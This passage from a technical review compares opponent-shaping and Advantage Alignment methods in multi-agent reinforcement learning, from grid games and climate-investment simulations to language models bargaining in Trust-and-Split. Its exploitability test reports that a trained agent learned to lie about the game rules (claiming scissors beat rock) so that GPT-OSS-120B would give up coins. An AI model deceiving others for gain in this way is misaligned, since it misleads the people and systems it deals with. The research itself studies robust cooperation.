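The size of SHAPER's lead in the prisoner's dilemma version is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives M-FOS a median of 10.5, but its mean is 15.5 with a standard deviation of 1.3. A median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean, so at least one of these figures is wrong or mislabelled. SHAPER's mean and median agree.

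Shapers trained separately did not reliably cooperate. SHAPER earned 7.3 against M-FOS, which earned 5.1, although two copies of either method earned about 16 each when they played each other.

SHAPER's training also required a lot of computation. Each lifetime has 500 episodes of 128 steps, and training covers 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidate networks. That is 64 billion steps, or 3.2 trillion if every candidate plays all 50 parallel games. One training run took about five days on eight GPUs.

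### Advantage Alignment with continuous actions and seven players

Advantage Alignment needs far less computation because it only changes the advantage in an ordinary policy gradient. Duque and colleagues tested it in a negotiation game with continuous actions, in which two players simultaneously bid between 0 and 5 for each item. If a player values an item at v and bids p while the other bids q, it receives

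p · v / max(5, p + q).

Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Suppose the player who values it at 5 bids 5. If the other bids 0, the rewards are 5 and 0. If the other also bids 5, they are 2.5 and 0.5. A player who bids 5 instead of 0 for an item it values at 1 gains 0.5 and reduces the other's reward by 2.5.

Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted an opponent that always bid 5.

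The larger test was Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot version of the apple-picking game Harvest, with seven agents and six bushes. Each agent sees only the pixels in a window around it. Duque and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for 34,000 steps. They then placed five copies of it in a game with two agents that overpick.

The score is the average reward of the five copies, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. The other methods were PPO, with and without summed rewards, and several standard Melting Pot baselines, some trained to benefit the group. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. However, the five copies played with two unfamiliar agents, which makes this a stronger test than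 self-play alone.

### The investment study

Duque and colleagues later applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over 100 years. By default, it has five companies and three investors. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each type of climate disaster in year t is

P₀ + μt / (1 + λU),

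where P₀ is the initial probability, μ sets how fast the risk grows, U is all the companies' spending on mitigation so far, and λ measures how effective that spending is.

A company pays the full cost of its mitigation but shares the benefit with the others. For a simplified version of the simulation, Duque and colleagues proved that this creates a social dilemma only for some values of λ. If λ is very low, mitigation benefits nobody, and if it is high enough, a company gains by paying for mitigation even if no other company does. The dilemma arises between these ranges, where mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it.

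With the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost only about sustainability ended up with much the same results as selfish ones, so there was little dilemma to solve. Duque and colleagues therefore tried four multipliers for λ and chose 70, which produced the clearest differences between selfish and sustainability-minded agents. Their results are for this modified simulation.

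Agents trained with Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO agents with or without a reward for sustainability. They brought climate risk down to the lowest possible level, 0.48, and spent less on mitigation than any of the PPO groups. They spent mainly when risk was rising, while selfish PPO companies spent erratically throughout. In a pure free-rider problem, selfish agents would spend too little, but here they spent more than the cooperative ones, so some of the gain must come from better timing and coordination rather than from overcoming selfishness.

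Advantage Alignment also beat PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards, including a version whose critic sees the whole simulation during training. With more than two companies and two investors, the agents with summed rewards no longer found the best policies, perhaps because it was hard to learn how each agent's actions affected the total. Advantage Alignment still worked with up to ten agents.

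All the companies shared one network, and all the investors shared another. PPO agents did worse with this arrangement, so Duque and colleagues compared each method in its better form. The experiment shows that agents using the same method can cooperate in a complex game, but not that one such agent could steer independent companies.

None of these large-scale comparisons included another shaping method. Duque and colleagues left out LOLA because of its higher-order derivatives, M-FOS and Best Response Shaping because of their running time, and LOQA because it requires discrete actions.

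### ShapeLLM: shaping through a prompt

Language models begin with habits learned from human text, so they might not drift to defection as small networks do. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested this with gemma-2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Each model read a description of a matrix game (the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken or Stag Hunt) and replied with a single letter for its move. PPO then adjusted a small set of added weights.

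The paper's method, ShapeLLM, follows SHAPER but replaces its recurrent memory with text. The naive learner's prompt contains the payoffs and both players' last moves. The shaper's prompt also contains a count of each outcome so far in the lifetime, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The last moves provide memory within a match, and the counts provide memory across matches without making the prompt longer each round. A lifetime has five matches of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The naive learner updates after each match, and the shaper updates only at the end of the lifetime.

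In Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Both get 2 if they both swerve and −5 if they crash. Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each, because each run settled on one player going straight and the other swerving. The shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the opponent learned to swerve. In matching pennies, the shaper averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1.

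The extra information alone did not produce these results. When a naive learner received similar counts, cleared after each match, it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken it earned 2.60, but only 1.00 after the experimenters changed the letters that stood for its opponent's moves. ShapeLLM earned 2.99 against an opponent with those same letters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's score of 3.96 exceeds the extortion limit of about 3.67 for this version's payoffs. The opponent did not learn to defect, probably because it had almost stopped trying defection. In a related test, both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and some runs stayed at that rate until the experimenters rewarded exploration. The opponent's weakness may therefore come partly from how it explores, which a different training method could correct.

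ShapeLLM requires less access than earlier meta-game methods. The shaper sees its opponent's moves and payoff table, but not its policy. The paper describes no reset of the opponent between lifetimes, and the researchers tested each shaper with the opponent it trained alongside, so the shaper appears to learn during one continuous interaction with the same opponent. However, the researchers chose different training settings for different games and opponents. Finding such settings may require repeated runs against the same opponent, which a real rival would not allow.

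### Advantage Alignment in language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used larger models and games with more room for strategy. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play greedily in all three of the paper's games. Before training, every model scored above the mutual-defection payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

The most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, involves conversation and private information. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 and 5, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand takes all the coins,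 the average is 50. Both players see the hands and requests after each round, so they can punish lies.

The version of Advantage Alignment for language models differs from the original in two ways. First, because critics are hard to train for such models, it runs several games with the same random seed and estimates an advantage as one game's return minus the average return of the others. Second, the agent plays against a stored earlier version of itself in half of the games.

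The table shows the rewards per round of Qwen-2.5-7B agents in Trust-and-Split, averaged over eight training runs.

| Partner | Advantage Alignment agent | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Agent trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, close to full cooperation. The agents lost only a little to greedy partners and took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. By contrast, agents trained on summed rewards earned 17.5 against greedy partners.

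Without stored versions, the agents became greedy in a second bargaining game, and without the shared seeds they made no progress in Trust-and-Split. Removing the Advantage Alignment term made the agents greedy in every run. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

To test exploitability, the researchers froze one agent and trained a new one against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to make false claims about the rules, such as that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted these claims and gave up coins. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the trained policy resists exploitation, but a frozen policy cannot adjust to how its opponent learns.

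### What the larger experiments required

| Experiment | Information about others in training | Opponent resets | Interaction in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER, grid games | What it sees on the grid, including the other's coins after a meeting | Yes, a new learner for each lifetime | 64 billion steps or more |
| Advantage Alignment, Commons Harvest | Others' rewards | No | 34,000 training steps |
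| Advantage Alignment, investment | Others' rewards | No | 70 million steps |
| ShapeLLM | Moves and payoff table | None described | At most about 150,000 rounds |
| Advantage Alignment, Trust-and-Split | Other player's rewards | No | Roughly 90,000 games of ten rounds |

The ShapeLLM figure assumes that each of up to 300 training epochs is one lifetime, and the Trust-and-Split figure assumes one batch of 64 games per update. The language models needed far less play than SHAPER, but they had already learned a lot from text.

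After training, none of these agents needs the others' rewards or policies. During training, SHAPER influenced an independent learner in a fairly complex game, but only with resets and one opponent. Advantage Alignment handled many players without resets, but its agents trained with copies of themselves and used one another's rewards. ShapeLLM came closest to avoiding both methods' training requirements, though only in games with two moves.

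There is little or no evidence on how the other methods perform at this scale. In their own papers, the hardest game used to test LOLA, POLA, LOQA, Best Response Shaping, DUOS and the Reciprocator was the Coin Game, and the hardest for COALA-PG was a two-player version of Cleanup. LOLA is a poor candidate for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. The Reciprocator avoids this problem by using only ordinary policy gradients, but Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing power to test it on harder games. With several opponents, it would also need to track a separate balance for each one.

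Weis and colleagues describe training sequence models against varied partners as a scalable path to cooperation, and language models already adapt to what they read. But so far their evidence comes from the 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Their PPI algorithm simulates the future separately for every possible action, which is easy with two moves but impractical when an action is a written message. Their A2C agents avoid that problem, but their cooperation was less stable than that of the PPI agents.
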